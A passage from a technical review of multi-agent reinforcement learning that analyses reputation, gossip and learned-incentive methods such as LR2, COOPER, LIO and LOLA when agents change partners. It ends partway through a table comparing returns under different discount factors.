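The learned scoring itself seems to have added little. Image scoring, a much older rule, gives agents a good score for cooperating and a bad one for defecting. With this rule in place of the learned scoring, agents cooperated 80 percent of the time at $T = 1.30$, compared with 82 percent for LR2, and 11 percent at $T = 1.37$, compared with 15 percent. LR2's developers nevertheless conclude in the main text that predefined norms do not foster cooperation in these populations. If the agents in this comparison also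 had their rewards scaled, as seems likely, the scaling produced most of the cooperation.

The appendix also has some evidence about changing partners. In well-mixed populations, where agents meet others from the whole population instead of fixed neighbours, LR2 reached at least 98 percent cooperation with one or four opponents per round, compared with 15 to 82 percent on the lattice at the same payoffs. Cooperation collapsed with eight opponents, both in well-mixed populations and on a lattice with eight neighbours. So the number of simultaneous partners mattered more than whether they stayed the same.

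LR2 is much less robust to agents that ignore their reputations. When 10 percent of the agents gave almost all their weight to extrinsic reward, cooperation at $T = 1.3$ fell from 82 to 35 percent, and when 30 percent did, cooperation vanished. As with DRIVE, it is therefore unclear why a self-interested owner would adopt LR2.

### When agents judge the same conduct differently

Image scoring ignores the partner's reputation, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector damages its own. Stern Judging avoids this by giving a good score to an agent that helps a good partner or refuses a bad one, and a bad score to an agent that does the opposite. Each judgement then depends on an earlier judgement of the partner. If A thinks C is bad and refuses to help it, but B thinks C is good, B will judge A badly. Others may in turn judge B by how it treats A.

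*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) reviews theory showing that private disagreement about reputations can undermine cooperation. If individuals' opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable, which means that none can resist invasion by a few players using another strategy. These results come mainly from models in which successful strategies spread by selection, so they may not hold for agents that learn by reinforcement.

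On LR2's lattice, Stern Judging produced no cooperation. Disagreement may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that an agent has to make the same move against all four neighbours, so when they include both good and bad agents, it must treat some of them wrongly.

LR2 penalises an agent when its score for a neighbour differs from the scores others give that neighbour. Of the penalty weights tested from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.2 gave the most cooperation in every case. At $T = 1.37$, a weight of 1 gave the least. Agreement probably helps little if agents agree on the wrong score, and a heavy penalty gives them less reason to find the right one.

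### Gossip among agents that regroup or move

Agents can also bring their opinions closer together by exchanging them. In Wu's method, from October 2026, agents gossip with whoever is nearby, and both their partners and the agents they gossip with change.

When agent $i$ sees agent $j$ do something that a fixed rule counts as good or bad, it records a judgement $\sigma_{ij}$ of +1 or −1 and updates its opinion:

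$$\omega_{ij} = \alpha\, o_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{ij}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the agent's previous opinion and $\alpha$ is the weight on that opinion. If the agent sees nothing relevant, this step leaves its opinion unchanged. It then replaces its opinion with the average of its own and those of all the agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. For example, with $\alpha = 0.9$, an agent whose opinion of another is 0.5 lowers it to 0.35 after seeing it do something bad. If two agents in range hold opinions of 0.55 and 0.6, averaging brings the observer's opinion back to 0.5. The other two also move towards the observer's opinion, even though they did not see the event.

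Finally, the method averages all the agents' opinions of $j$, smooths the result over recent judgements, and uses it as $j$'s reputation $E_j$. Each agent learns from its extrinsic reward plus its reputation, which lies between −1 and 1. The agents learn with a deep Q-network, a Q-learner built on a neural network.

In the first experiment, 15 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each agent 2, mutual defection gave each 1, and exploitation gave the defector 3 and the cooperator 0. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agents regrouped at random into three tables of five, and each agent played the same move against everyone at its table. A cooperator received +1 from its tablemates. A defector received −1 from those that had cooperated and no judgement from those that had also defected, so defection was judged negatively only when it exploited a cooperator.

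Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds, averaged over ten runs, while agents without them almost always defected. The broadcast radius made little difference. But Wu did not run this game with private opinions, so the experiment cannot show whether gossip was necessary.

Harvest was a different test because its ten agents moved about the map, so their neighbours changed. Under the fixed rule, an observer judged an agent badly for eating one of the last two apples in the observer's view, and well for standing next to such an apple without eating it. If the observer saw no apples, it judged everyone in view badly. It also judged an agent badly for using the time-out beam, unless the target's reputation was negative.

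Without reputation, the average return per agent peaked near 67 and then fell to about 50 as agents learned to strip the apples. With reputation, it exceeded 110 at every broadcast radius. These returns count only apples, so the group did harvest more. Agents also spread their harvesting more evenly over the episode and removed one another from play less often.

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the radius mattered here:

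| Who shared opinions | Return and sustainability | Equality of returns | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Lowest with reputation, but well above no reputation | About the same as without reputation | Timing of harvests varied widely between runs |
| Agents within 5 cells | Intermediate | High | More consistent between runs |
| Everyone | Highest | Lowest | Beams most often hit agents with negative reputations |

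Wu suggests that sharing opinions with everyone lowered equality because an agent with a bad reputation could no longer find anyone unaware of it. Others kept removing the agent from play, which made it harder for the agent to recover because it could not earn credit for sparing apples while out of the game. More information about partners raised the total but left some agents worse off than others.

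### How much the reward decides in advance

These agents may have cooperated simply because cooperation was rewarded directly. In Wu's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains an agent 1 per round. But an agent that always cooperates ends with a reputation close to 1, while one that always exploits cooperators ends close to −1. Reputation is added directly to the agent's reward, so this gap is worth about 2 per round. Cooperating therefore earns more in the long run, even if no partner ever looks at the agent's reputation.

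In Harvest, the reputation term can be even larger relative to the rest of the reward. An agent collects about 110 apples in an episode of 1,000 steps, but a reputation of 0.2 throughout the episode adds 200 to its learning reward. Since the rule gives credit for sparing the last apples, the designer has in effect specified the desired behaviour and offered a large bonus for it, whereas LIO agents had to work out what to reward.

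Indirect reciprocity would require agents to seek a good reputation because others treat them better for it. Wu did not run the obvious test, which would let agents see opinions but remove reputation from their reward. In a similar test of LR2, agents stopped cooperating at $T = 1.3$ and $S = -0.3$. Wu's payoffs are harsher on the same scale, at $T = 2$ and $S = -1$.

The gossip is also less local than it looks, because $E_j$ averages the opinions of the whole population whatever the broadcast radius. Even an agent that shares its opinions with nobody has a reward that depends on what everyone thinks of it, so something must collect those opinions and average them. The rule about beams uses the same average to decide whether the target deserved to be hit. This population-wide average may partly explain why the radius had so little effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wu's explanation is that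 agents who regroup every round soon see most of the population for themselves. Chiva Gil (2026) lists central assignment of reputations among the common assumptions that researchers still need to relax, along with perfect observation and populations of identical agents.

Wu also assumes that agents report their opinions truthfully, and by the formulas above, a single liar could greatly lower another agent's reputation. Suppose one of the 15 agents always reports −1 about an agent that always cooperates. If nobody shares opinions, the victim's reputation settles at about 0.86, because 13 honest opinions of 1 outweigh the lie. If everyone shares opinions, the lie enters every agent's opinion at each step, and only the four tablemates have fresh evidence against it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the victim's reputation would settle at about −0.46. A smaller $\alpha$ would give fresh evidence more weight,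 and at 0.5 the reputation would be about 0.3.

### COOPER: learning what a score should mean

Song and colleagues' method, COOPER (June 2026), learns from extrinsic reward alone, without the fixed norm or the reward for reputation.

Each COOPER agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. At each step, one small network combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours on a communication graph. The agent then plays a randomly assigned partner, choosing its move partly from the scores. Afterwards, a second network updates the partner's score using the pair's last two encounters. In training, the policy takes the updated scores as input, so the gradient from the agent's reward passes through the policy into both networks. The agent therefore learns to assign whatever scores help it choose better moves. This requires derivatives of its own networks, but not of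 its partner's learning step.

Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among nine scripted agents that already used reputations. In one test, the scripted agents defected against anyone whose score was below 0.5, and without the COOPER agent they would have defected forever. The COOPER agent cooperated until its score passed the threshold, and the scripted agents then cooperated with it. When it was at the centre of the communication graph, its high ratings of them also spread, and they began to cooperate with one another.

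In a mixed population, the COOPER agent scored each type of agent differently and cooperated slightly less with unconditional cooperators. It could not simply exploit them, because other agents would have found out. These tests are good evidence that a selfish learner will earn a reputation to get better treatment if its partners already act on reputations.

Establishing such a system from scratch was harder. In the donation game, an agent can give up 0.3 so that its partner gains 0.5. The table shows how often agents cooperated when all of them used COOPER and learned together. Their communication graph was scale-free, meaning that a few agents had many links and most had few.

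| Agents | Condition | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Initial scores of 0, truthful gossip | 0.726 |
| 30 | Same | 0.398 |
| 60 | Same | 0.336 |
| 10 | Agents can manipulate their gossip | 0.47 |
| 10 | Initial scores of −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | Random initial scores | 0.48 |
| 10 | Initial scores of 1 | 0.38 |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation fell in larger populations because gossip took more steps to reach everyone. The average distance between two agents rose from about 1.6 links with 10 agents to about 3 with 60. Training length may also have mattered, since the larger populations trained for the same number of steps as the smaller ones.

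Partners changed at random, but episodes were long enough for each pair to meet about five times, so agents could also repay one another directly. When Song and colleagues removed the network that learns from an agent's own encounters, cooperation did not emerge, while removing gossip only reduced it. *Reputation or personal experience?* likewise reports that cooperation was very robust in a model that used both. COOPER therefore supplements what an agent knows about a partner, but the evidence does not show that gossip alone could replace that knowledge.

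On a fully connected graph, the agents learned a strange norm in which an agent lowers its partner's score by about 1 after cooperating with it and raises the score by about 1 after defecting. The agent cooperates if its partner's score is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. Two such agents start at 0 and cooperate, which lowers both scores to −1. They then defect, which brings the scores back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Each earns 0.2 when they cooperate and nothing when they defect.

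Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium because an agent that defects once and then returns to the norm gains nothing. But under the rule as they describe it, an agent's next move depends on its own last move, not its partner's. A partner that always defected would receive 0.5 in every second encounter and give up nothing, averaging 0.25 per encounter instead of 0.1. Gossip might change this in a larger group, but with two agents the score does not record the partner's conduct. Agents on the scale-free graph learned more cooperative habits, especially those with few links.

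COOPER cooperated more than LR2 in a milder version of the game, where helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1. On LR2's scale, that version has $T = 1.25$ and $S = -0.25$, close to the payoffs at which LR2's developers reported success. When helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.3, the equivalent values are $T = 2.5$ and $S = -1.5$, much harsher than any they tried.

In a population of ten, Song and colleagues also found that COOPER cooperated far more than LOLA or Advantage Alignment. This is relevant to the case against opponent shaping under changing partners, but it does not show that changing partners caused the difference, because every method faced random partners and there were no fixed pairs for comparison. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each method used the reputation scores in its observations.

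COOPER's communication graph also stayed fixed. Song and colleagues leave changing graphs and reputations richer than a single number to future work. Agents built on language models might exchange such reputations in words, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* describes reasoning about decentralised gossip as a promising way for self-interested language-model agents to maintain cooperation.

The populations in the LR2, Gossip Agents and COOPER experiments also stayed the same, so none of them tested what happens when a stranger arrives with no reputation. COOPER's sensitivity to initial scores suggests that a newcomer's starting score could matter a great deal. If it is high, agents will trust newcomers before they have earned it, and if it is low, newcomers may never get the chance to prove themselves. Even a neutral score of 0 would let an agent with a negative reputation improve it by leaving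 and returning under a new identity.

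## What a payer must know, and what changes when partners change

An LIO payer would need to know far more about a newcomer than its reputation score. Yang and colleagues did not test LIO with changing partners, so the argument against using it in that setting is based mainly on its equations, with some indirect evidence from related methods.

### What LIO assumes about its recipients

LIO's gradient multiplies a learning term, for how a payment changes the recipient's policy, by a benefit term, for what that change is worth to the payer. For a recipient $j$ that uses the plain policy gradient, the learning term is

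$$\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j = \beta \sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a^j_t\mid o^j_t)\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}G^j_t\right)^T$$

where $\beta$ is the recipient's step size and $G^j_t$ is its return from step $t$ onwards, including payments. The payer estimates the benefit term from the next episode, which the hats mark:

$$\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i \approx \sum_{t} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j}\log\pi_{\hat\theta^j}(\hat a^j_t\mid \hat o^j_t)\,\hat G^i_t$$

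Here $\hat G^i_t$ is the payer's own extrinsic return from step $t$ onwards. Together, these formulas and the incentive function contain everything the payer has to know.

| What the payer needs | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of numbered agents | The incentive function has one output per number |
| Everyone else's actions | Input to the incentive function at every step |
| Each recipient's observations | $o^j_t$ and $\hat o^j_t$ |
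| Each recipient's rewards | $G^j_t$, which determines the updated policy |
| Each recipient's policy | $\pi^j$, before and after the update |
| Its learning rule and step size | The form of the learning term, and $\beta$ |
| A recipient that stays | The next episode, which supplies the benefit term |

Yang and colleagues argue that these requirements are not a great burden, because an agent could not pay others rationally without seeing what they observe, do and earn. That seems too strong, because an agent that pays for cleaning has to see that somebody cleaned, but not what the cleaner saw or earned.

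The recipient's rewards may matter less than the list suggests. Its extrinsic rewards and the payments it receives from other agents are part of $G^j_t$, but they don't depend on the payer's incentive function, so they disappear from the learning term. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the 1 that the recipient loses by cooperating has no effect on how much a higher payment raises its probability of cooperating. The payer uses the recipient's rewards only to work out the updated policy, and it could instead fit a model to the recipient's behaviour in the next episode. Yang and colleagues did not test this shortcut.

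The step size $\beta$ is harder to do without. In the same example, an extra unit of payment for cooperation was worth 0.2 to the payer when $\beta$ was 0.1, against an immediate expected cost of 0.5. If $\beta$ were 0.3, the extra unit would be worth 0.6 and the payer should offer it. A payer that has just met a recipient has little evidence about which case it faces. It could also be wrong about the learning rule. If the recipient has stopped learning, payments will not change the recipient's policy.

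Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, point out that LIO and similar methods need information about the other agent every time they update. Their alternative, DUOS, needs it only in an earlier training phase. In that phase, they trained a network over many simulated relationships of 100 matches, against copies of the agent, naive learners, fixed strategies and agents trained to exploit it. The network is then fixed. After each match of 20 rounds, it takes as input the agent's own record of the match, including how often each situation arose, how often the partner cooperated in it and what the agent earned. It then adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation.

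DUOS then entered a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament of nine methods, with 50 matches per pair. It had no access to its partners' policies, payoffs or learning rules, yet it scored highest, with 2.18 per round, where mutual cooperation yields 3. Advantage Alignment did not take part because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its published result in this game. An agent can therefore influence a learner without knowing most of the items in the table. But DUOS has only one partner at a time and acts only through its moves, not through payments, so its result is at best indirect evidence that a payer could manage with as little information.

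### Numbered places for agents that come and go

The incentive function takes agent 3's action as one of its inputs and gives agent 3's reward as its third output. If agent 3 leaves, the network still needs a value for that input. If a newcomer is given the number 3, the payer treats it as the agent that left. Suppose a payer has learned to reward agent 3 for cleaning and to give agent 4 nothing. A good cleaner that joins as agent 4 will get nothing until the payer learns to reward it. The gradient is also wrong during the changeover, because it combines the departed agent's learning step with the newcomer's behaviour in the next episode. If the group grows to include more agents than the network has outputs, there is no output for the additional agents.

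Models of open populations, such as the one in *TANDEM*, don't assume a fixed list of agents. But an agent can also change while keeping its number. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes the arrival and departure of agents from "frame openness", in which an agent's goals, preferences or capabilities change. Saleh Abadi and Soh argue that a change in capability affects learning in much the same way as replacing the agent. If a cleaner's beam stops working, the payer's model of that cleaner is wrong even though the list of agents is still correct.

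In their firefighting experiments, Saleh Abadi and Soh used padding and masking to handle varying numbers of agents. Padding reserves enough places for the largest expected group and fills the empty ones with placeholder values. Masking blocks actions that are currently impossible. They used both because they knew of no implementation of their two learning algorithms that could handle an unlimited number of agents, and they acknowledge that these techniques only partly capture openness. A padded LIO network would keep running as agents came and went, but it would still treat a newcomer as the agent that previously held its place.

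### Too few meetings, and too much learning between them

If every agent models every other, a population of $n$ agents needs $n(n-1)$ models. That is 20 models for 5 agents, 132 for the 12 agents in the larger Harvest experiments, and 159,600 for 400 agents, the population size used to test LR2. The last figure assumes that any two agents can meet. When each agent plays only with its four neighbours on a lattice, a population of 400 needs only 1,600 models.

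Data are probably a bigger obstacle than computation, since each agent has to maintain only its own models, at most 399 of them. At Wu's random tables of five, each of the 15 agents had a 4/14 chance of meeting any particular other agent in a given round, so it met each one about every three or four rounds. With four random partners among 400 agents, the chance is 4/399, or about once in 100 rounds.

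Even a very simple model of a partner takes many meetings to learn. Estimating a single probability of cooperating to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, takes up to about 96 observations. An agent that sees one move per meeting would need 96 rounds with a permanent partner, about 340 rounds in the group of 15, and almost 9,600 in the population of 400. The decentralised version of LIO has to estimate a whole neural network, and this works when every episode brings new data about every recipient.

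Meanwhile, the recipients keep learning. If agents update after every round, a payer's information about an agent in the large population is typically about 100 updates old when the two next meet. Waiting for more data doesn't solve this, because the oldest observations describe a policy the agent no longer has. New arrivals make the problem worse. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which studies groups that repeatedly choose among options with uncertain rewards, finds that newcomers with less accurate prior information add more uncertainty to the group's learning.

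Opponent modelling can work well, however, when an agent has enough contact with each partner. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, a version of LOLA that fitted a model to its partner's moves came second in the Prisoner's Dilemma, scoring 1.96 per round. It played 1,000 rounds with each partner, in 50 matches of 20, and its model had only five probabilities. In a population of 400 where agents meet at random for one round at a time, two agents would need about 100,000 rounds to play 1,000 together.

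### When the payer cannot see the effect

If the recipient is absent from the episode that follows its update, it takes no actions there, so the benefit term, which sums over those actions, is zero. This part of the payer's objective then contains only the cost of paying. The payer will therefore learn to pay less, even if the payment worked and the recipient is now cooperating with somebody else.

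A payer could also draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* notes that a change in who is active can change which option is best for the group, even if each agent's own rewards stay the same. By the same logic, a payer's return may rise after a payment only because its new partners are more cooperative than the old ones. Saleh Abadi and Soh describe a related problem in teams with a shared goal, where an agent may leave mid-episode, before a reward it helped to earn arrives. The learning method then loses the credit or gives it to the wrong agent.

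The tournament provides some evidence of how much shaping depends on a continuing relationship. DUOS gradually led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9 percent of rounds by the last match, while cooperating in only 16.4 percent itself. Lee and colleagues then replayed these relationships with the final DUOS policy fixed from the start. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds in the last match, and DUOS's reward per round in that match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. DUOS had succeeded because of the order in which it changed its behaviour. If a new learner replaced the old one near the end, the final policy would be nearly useless, and DUOS would have to start the process again.

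Shorter relationships also brought lower rewards. DUOS averaged 1.95 per round over 10 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 2.18 over 50. In Stag Hunt, the corresponding scores were 3.05 and 3.42. Reciprocator, another method in the tournament, had little time to influence its partners in the Coin Game. Each pair played 16 episodes, but in Reciprocator's original experiments the effect on partners appeared only after about 25.

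With a good enough model of the recipient, the payer could in principle make up for the missing evidence. It could simulate the recipient's update and later behaviour to estimate a payment's effect without being present. It would also have to estimate whether they will meet again.

### Paying for the benefit of strangers

Suppose a payment costs the payer 1 and permanently raises the recipient's probability of cooperating by 0.05. Each meeting in which the recipient cooperates is worth 2 to its partner. These numbers are an invented illustration and do not come from any experiment. The payment adds $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ to the expected value of every later meeting with the recipient. If the payer meets the recipient in every round from the next one onwards, and its discount factor is 0.99, it gets back

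$$0.1 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = 0.1 \times \frac{0.99}{1-0.99} = 9.9$$

If the two meet only in some rounds, the payer has to multiply this figure by the chance of a meeting.

| Who meets whom | Chance of meeting per round | What the payer gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent partners | 1 | 9.9 |
| 15 agents in random groups of five | 4/14 | 2.8 |
| 400 agents with four random partners each | 4/399 | 0.1 |

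The payment is very profitable with a permanent partner and still profitable in the group of 15. In the population of 400, the payer loses nine tenths of what it spent. To break even, the payer needs at least a 10 percent chance of meeting the recipient in each round.

The payment is equally effective in both randomly matched populations. The recipient has four partners in every round, who together gain 39.6 from its improved behaviour. The payer's share of this gain is one fourteenth in the small population and one 399th in the large one. All agents would be better off if they all made such payments, but each would do better still by leaving them to others, so paying becomes a second-order social dilemma.

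Even with a perfect model of the recipient's policy, learning rule and step size, a payer would expect to get back only 0.1, so a self-interested agent would keep its money. The obstacle is the payer's objective, which counts only its own extrinsic return. IQ-Flow's central designer counts everyone's reward, so it would value the payment at 39.6 in either population.

The example also assumes that payments work only by changing the recipient's later behaviour. A recipient that already expected to be paid for cooperating might cooperate at the first meeting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its cooperation raises the payer's reward by 2 and lowers its own by only 1, so a payment of 1.5 would leave both better off immediately. However, an LIO agent pays after seeing the recipient's action. If it doesn't expect to meet the recipient again, it would do better to pay nothing, unless a binding contract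 or its reputation gave it a reason to pay.

### Replacing individual models

Defenders of partner modelling can reply that an agent doesn't need a separate model of every partner, or that partners in practice change slowly. Each reply helps with some of these difficulties:

| Reply | Numbered places | Too little data | Unseen effects | Benefit to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model for all partners | Removes | Reduces | No help if it predicts only actions | No help |
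| Models of types | Depends on the design | Reduces | Helps if types include how agents learn | No help |
| Model of the whole population | Removes | Largely removes | No help | No help |
| Slow turnover | Occurs less often | Reduces | Reduces | Removes only if the two also meet often |

A shared model is a single network that the agent trains on data from all its partners and then applies to each one present. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) developed one for an agent whose unfamiliar teammates can enter or leave without notice. It is a graph neural network, which can process any number of nodes and links. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works in more detail.

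A recurrent network first summarises each teammate's behaviour so far as a list of numbers. When a teammate leaves, the agent deletes its summary, and when one arrives, it starts a new one. A second network uses the summaries to predict what each teammate will do next. A third estimates how valuable any combination of actions would be to the agent, as a sum of contributions from individuals and pairs:

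$$Q(a) = \sum_{j} Q^j(a^j) + \sum_{j \neq k} Q^{j,k}(a^j, a^k)$$

The agent then chooses its action by averaging these values over its predictions of what the others will do. The sums include every agent present, so the number of agents can vary, and experience with one teammate improves predictions about the rest.

The contribution $Q^j(a^j)$ could be useful to a payer because it estimates how much a teammate's action benefits the agent, which is much the same as what LIO's benefit term measures. But the graph-based method has no counterpart to LIO's learning term. In the 2020 experiments, the teammates that came and went had fixed policies, so they could not have learned from payments.

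In the 2022 study of ordinary teamwork, agents with the shared model earned significantly more than those using other learning methods, including when teammates arrived and left in patterns that had not occurred in training. Agents that had learned only alongside one another did poorly with unfamiliar teammates, and LIO groups may have the same problem. Rahman and colleagues expect the value estimates to become unreliable if the model cannot identify teammates' types, for example because the team's composition changes very rapidly, but they did not see this in the environments they tested.

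### Recognising a kind of partner

An agent may also be able to recognise what type of partner it has met and use what it learned from earlier partners of that type. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced one such method, LIAM. At the start of an episode, the agent's estimate of its partner is roughly an average of all the partners it has trained with. It refines this estimate at each step using only its own observations and actions. During training it also needs the partners' observations and actions, so that it can learn to reconstruct them from its own.

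LIAM adapts within a single episode without requiring the agent to have met the partner before, which would help greatly with the shortage of data. However, the experiments used ten fixed policies per environment, so none of the partners learned. LIAM also keeps the numbered places, because the part that reconstructs the partners' behaviour needs more outputs as the number of agents grows.

To be useful to a payer, a type would have to cover how an agent learns as well as how it acts. Two recipients might both cooperate half the time, while one responds quickly to payments and the other has stopped learning. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to this. Its method, LILI, predicts the partner's next strategy from the last interaction, and the agent acts to increase its reward over many interactions. In one test,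 two robot arms played air hockey. The opponent aimed away from wherever the agent had last blocked, and the agent learned, without access to the opponent's rewards, to guide it into aiming where blocking was easiest.

LILI learns from consecutive interactions with the same partner, and Xie and colleagues focus on pairs of agents. Their main assumption is that a simple summary can capture a partner's strategy, but they acknowledge that this may fail if the partner learns by reinforcement, as LIO's recipients do. *RILI* (2022) criticises LILI for assuming that all partners change their strategies in the same fixed way and extends the approach to a series of partners that respond differently.

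Type models may thus let a payer predict a payment's effect even when it won't be present to observe that effect, but they don't give the payer a reason to pay if only strangers will benefit.

### Modelling the population as a whole

Some decisions do not require the agent to tell its partners apart. In the changing networks that Al Taha and colleagues analyse, an agent's costs depend on its own strategy $s_i$ and on a local aggregate of the others' strategies:

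$$z_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G_{ij}\,s_j$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the current strength of the link from agent $i$ to agent $j$, or zero if $j$ is absent. The agent can improve its strategy without knowing who is present, how they are connected or what any one of them is doing. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* similarly represents the current population with a summary that changes as agents arrive and leave, because the best decision depends only on their combined rewards.

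Such a summary needs no numbered places, and every meeting adds data to it. A payer could use it to choose a general rule, such as how much to give anyone who cleans, but could not tell from it which recipients would respond or which would have cleaned anyway. The formula also shows why population models do not help with benefits that go to strangers. Each agent's strategy has a weight of at most $1/N$ in the aggregate, so in a large population, a payment that improves one recipient's strategy hardly changes the payer's own situation.

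### How slow is slow enough?

If partners change slowly, a payer has more time to learn about each one and to benefit from its payments. Suppose that in the invented example the recipient leaves for good with probability $d$ after each round. The payer must then discount future meetings by $0.99(1-d)$ per round instead of 0.99. If the two meet in every round until the recipient leaves, the payer gets back 4.9 when $d$ is 1 percent, but only 0.8 when $d$ is 10 percent. The payment covers its cost as long as $d$ is below about 8 percent.

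Among 15 agents in random groups of five, the limit is about 1.8 percent. In the population of 400, the payment loses money even if nobody ever leaves. Slow turnover therefore doesn't make paying worthwhile if agents rarely meet the same partner. Agents might do better if they could choose their partners, because a payer could seek out the recipients it had improved. Son and colleagues note that partner choice can also give agents a reason to build a reputation for cooperating. But others would presumably seek out the same recipients, which would again reduce the payer's share of the benefit.

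Partners also change by learning, even when nobody leaves. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies what happens to one agent's knowledge while its partners learn. The paper follows patterns that appear in most of the agent's successful episodes, such as finding a key before reaching a door. It proves that such a pattern remains common enough to rely on for at least

$$\frac{m\,p_0}{c\,\eta\,(H-1)}$$

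episodes. The margin $m$ is how far the pattern's frequency starts above the required level, and $p_0$ is the initial share of episodes that succeed. The partners' learning rate is $\eta$, each update changes their policy by at most $c\eta$, and an episode has up to $H-1$ steps. With a margin of 0.1, success in half of all episodes, ten steps per episode and policy changes of at most 0.001, the guarantee covers only five episodes. The pattern may well last much longer, since this is a worst case.

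Halving the learning rate doubles the time a pattern is guaranteed to last. In a simple corridor that Malenfant could solve exactly, a pattern's actual lifetime was almost perfectly inversely proportional to the learning rate. The evidence from partners that really learned is weaker. An exploratory analysis of eight pairings in a foraging game suggests that agents begin to fail with their old partners as the patterns disappear.

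A payer's model of a recipient should likewise stay accurate for longer if the recipient learns slowly. But the recipient's step size also appears in LIO's learning term, where it scales the effect of each payment. If the recipient learns at half the speed, the payer's model may stay accurate for about twice as long, but each payment changes the recipient only half as much.

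## Experiments on changing partners and on knowing who the partner is

No published experiment appears to have tested LIO, or any similar method of learned payment, while agents joined and left at a controlled rate. The closest studies of LIO changed other conditions. Altmann and colleagues varied the rewards during training but kept the same agents. *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents* tried random starting positions in Cleanup, and also froze the incentive functions and then made the agents explore again. LIO was sensitive to these changes, and its frozen incentives did not reliably keep behaviour stable. An agent that starts exploring again is a little like a newcomer, but it has already learned from these incentives once.

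The experiments that do change partners leave out payments, and most also leave out partner models. They can still show how selfish learners cope with changing partners and whether knowing who their partner is helps them.

### LOLA with a new partner every round

The closest experiment to a direct test uses LOLA, whose agents influence partners through their moves. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, simulated 200,000 agents, with various mixes of naive and LOLA learners. At every step they paired all the agents at random, each pair played one game, and every agent updated its policy. A LOLA agent used its partner's exact policy, so it had nothing to estimate. But it calculated how to benefit from its partner's next learning step, and the agent had a different partner by the time that step took effect. Bouteiller and colleagues therefore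 treat each partner as a sample of the population and of the direction in which the population is changing.

In the published version, *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they report that LOLA promoted cooperation in Stag Hunt but delayed it in Hawk-Dove, where two aggressive players hurt each other. The LOLA formula suggests why. In their Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt a stag together get 1.8 each, an agent that hunts it alone gets 0, and a hare is always worth 1. Suppose an agent hunts the stag with probability $p$ and its partner does so with probability $q$. The agent's naive slope is $1.8q - 1$, so a naive learner moves towards the stag only if its partner hunts it more than 56 percent of the time. LOLA adds

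$$1.8\,\beta\,(3.6p - 1)$$

to that slope, where $\beta$ is the partner's learning rate. (This treats the probabilities themselves as the parameters. The simulations used a softmax, which changes the size of the added term but not its sign.) With $p = q = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the naive slope is −0.1 and LOLA adds 0.144. A naive learner would then drift towards hares and a LOLA learner towards the stag.

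In Hawk-Dove, a hawk takes 2 from a dove and leaves it with 0, two doves get 1 each, and two hawks lose 1 each. If $p$ is now the probability of playing hawk, LOLA adds $8\beta p$. This term is never negative, so LOLA always favours aggression, which teaches the partner to back down.

The simulations did not include the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same calculation applies to agents without memory. Whatever the agent does, the partner's slope is −1 and the partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, so the added term is zero. LOLA agents that met only once would learn to defect just as naive learners do. A payment can change the partner's slope, so an LIO payer can influence the partner in a way that a LOLA agent cannot, but it would still be improving a partner for somebody else's benefit. The Stag Hunt result offers some hope here, because an agent that nudges strangers towards hunting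 stag also meets strangers whom others have nudged.

### More neighbours, more defection

Son and colleagues studied how the number of possible partners affects ordinary selfish learners. Their 32 agents used deep Q-learning to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against randomly chosen neighbours on a graph. Each agent got 0.2 if both cooperated and −0.2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0.3 and the cooperator got −0.3. Before each game, an agent saw its opponent's last move, which might have been against a different agent.

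They generated 100 graphs of each of three types and trained the agents for 100,000 rounds on each graph. The results come from the last 100 rounds. Path length here means the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents.

| Graph type | How the graphs varied | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Any two agents are linked with the same probability, from 0.1 to 1 | Complete in most runs with a probability above 0.2 |
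| Watts–Strogatz | Four links per agent on average, with some redirected at random | Below 60 percent with paths longer than 3.5, reaching over 90 percent with paths shorter than 3 |
| Barabási–Albert | Each new agent brings one to four links, mostly to well-connected agents | At most 60 percent with paths longer than 3, over 80 percent in many graphs with paths shorter than 2.5 |

Son and colleagues explain the effect of denser graphs through the discount factor $\gamma$. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, an agent can expect these total returns:

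| Strategy | Return | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
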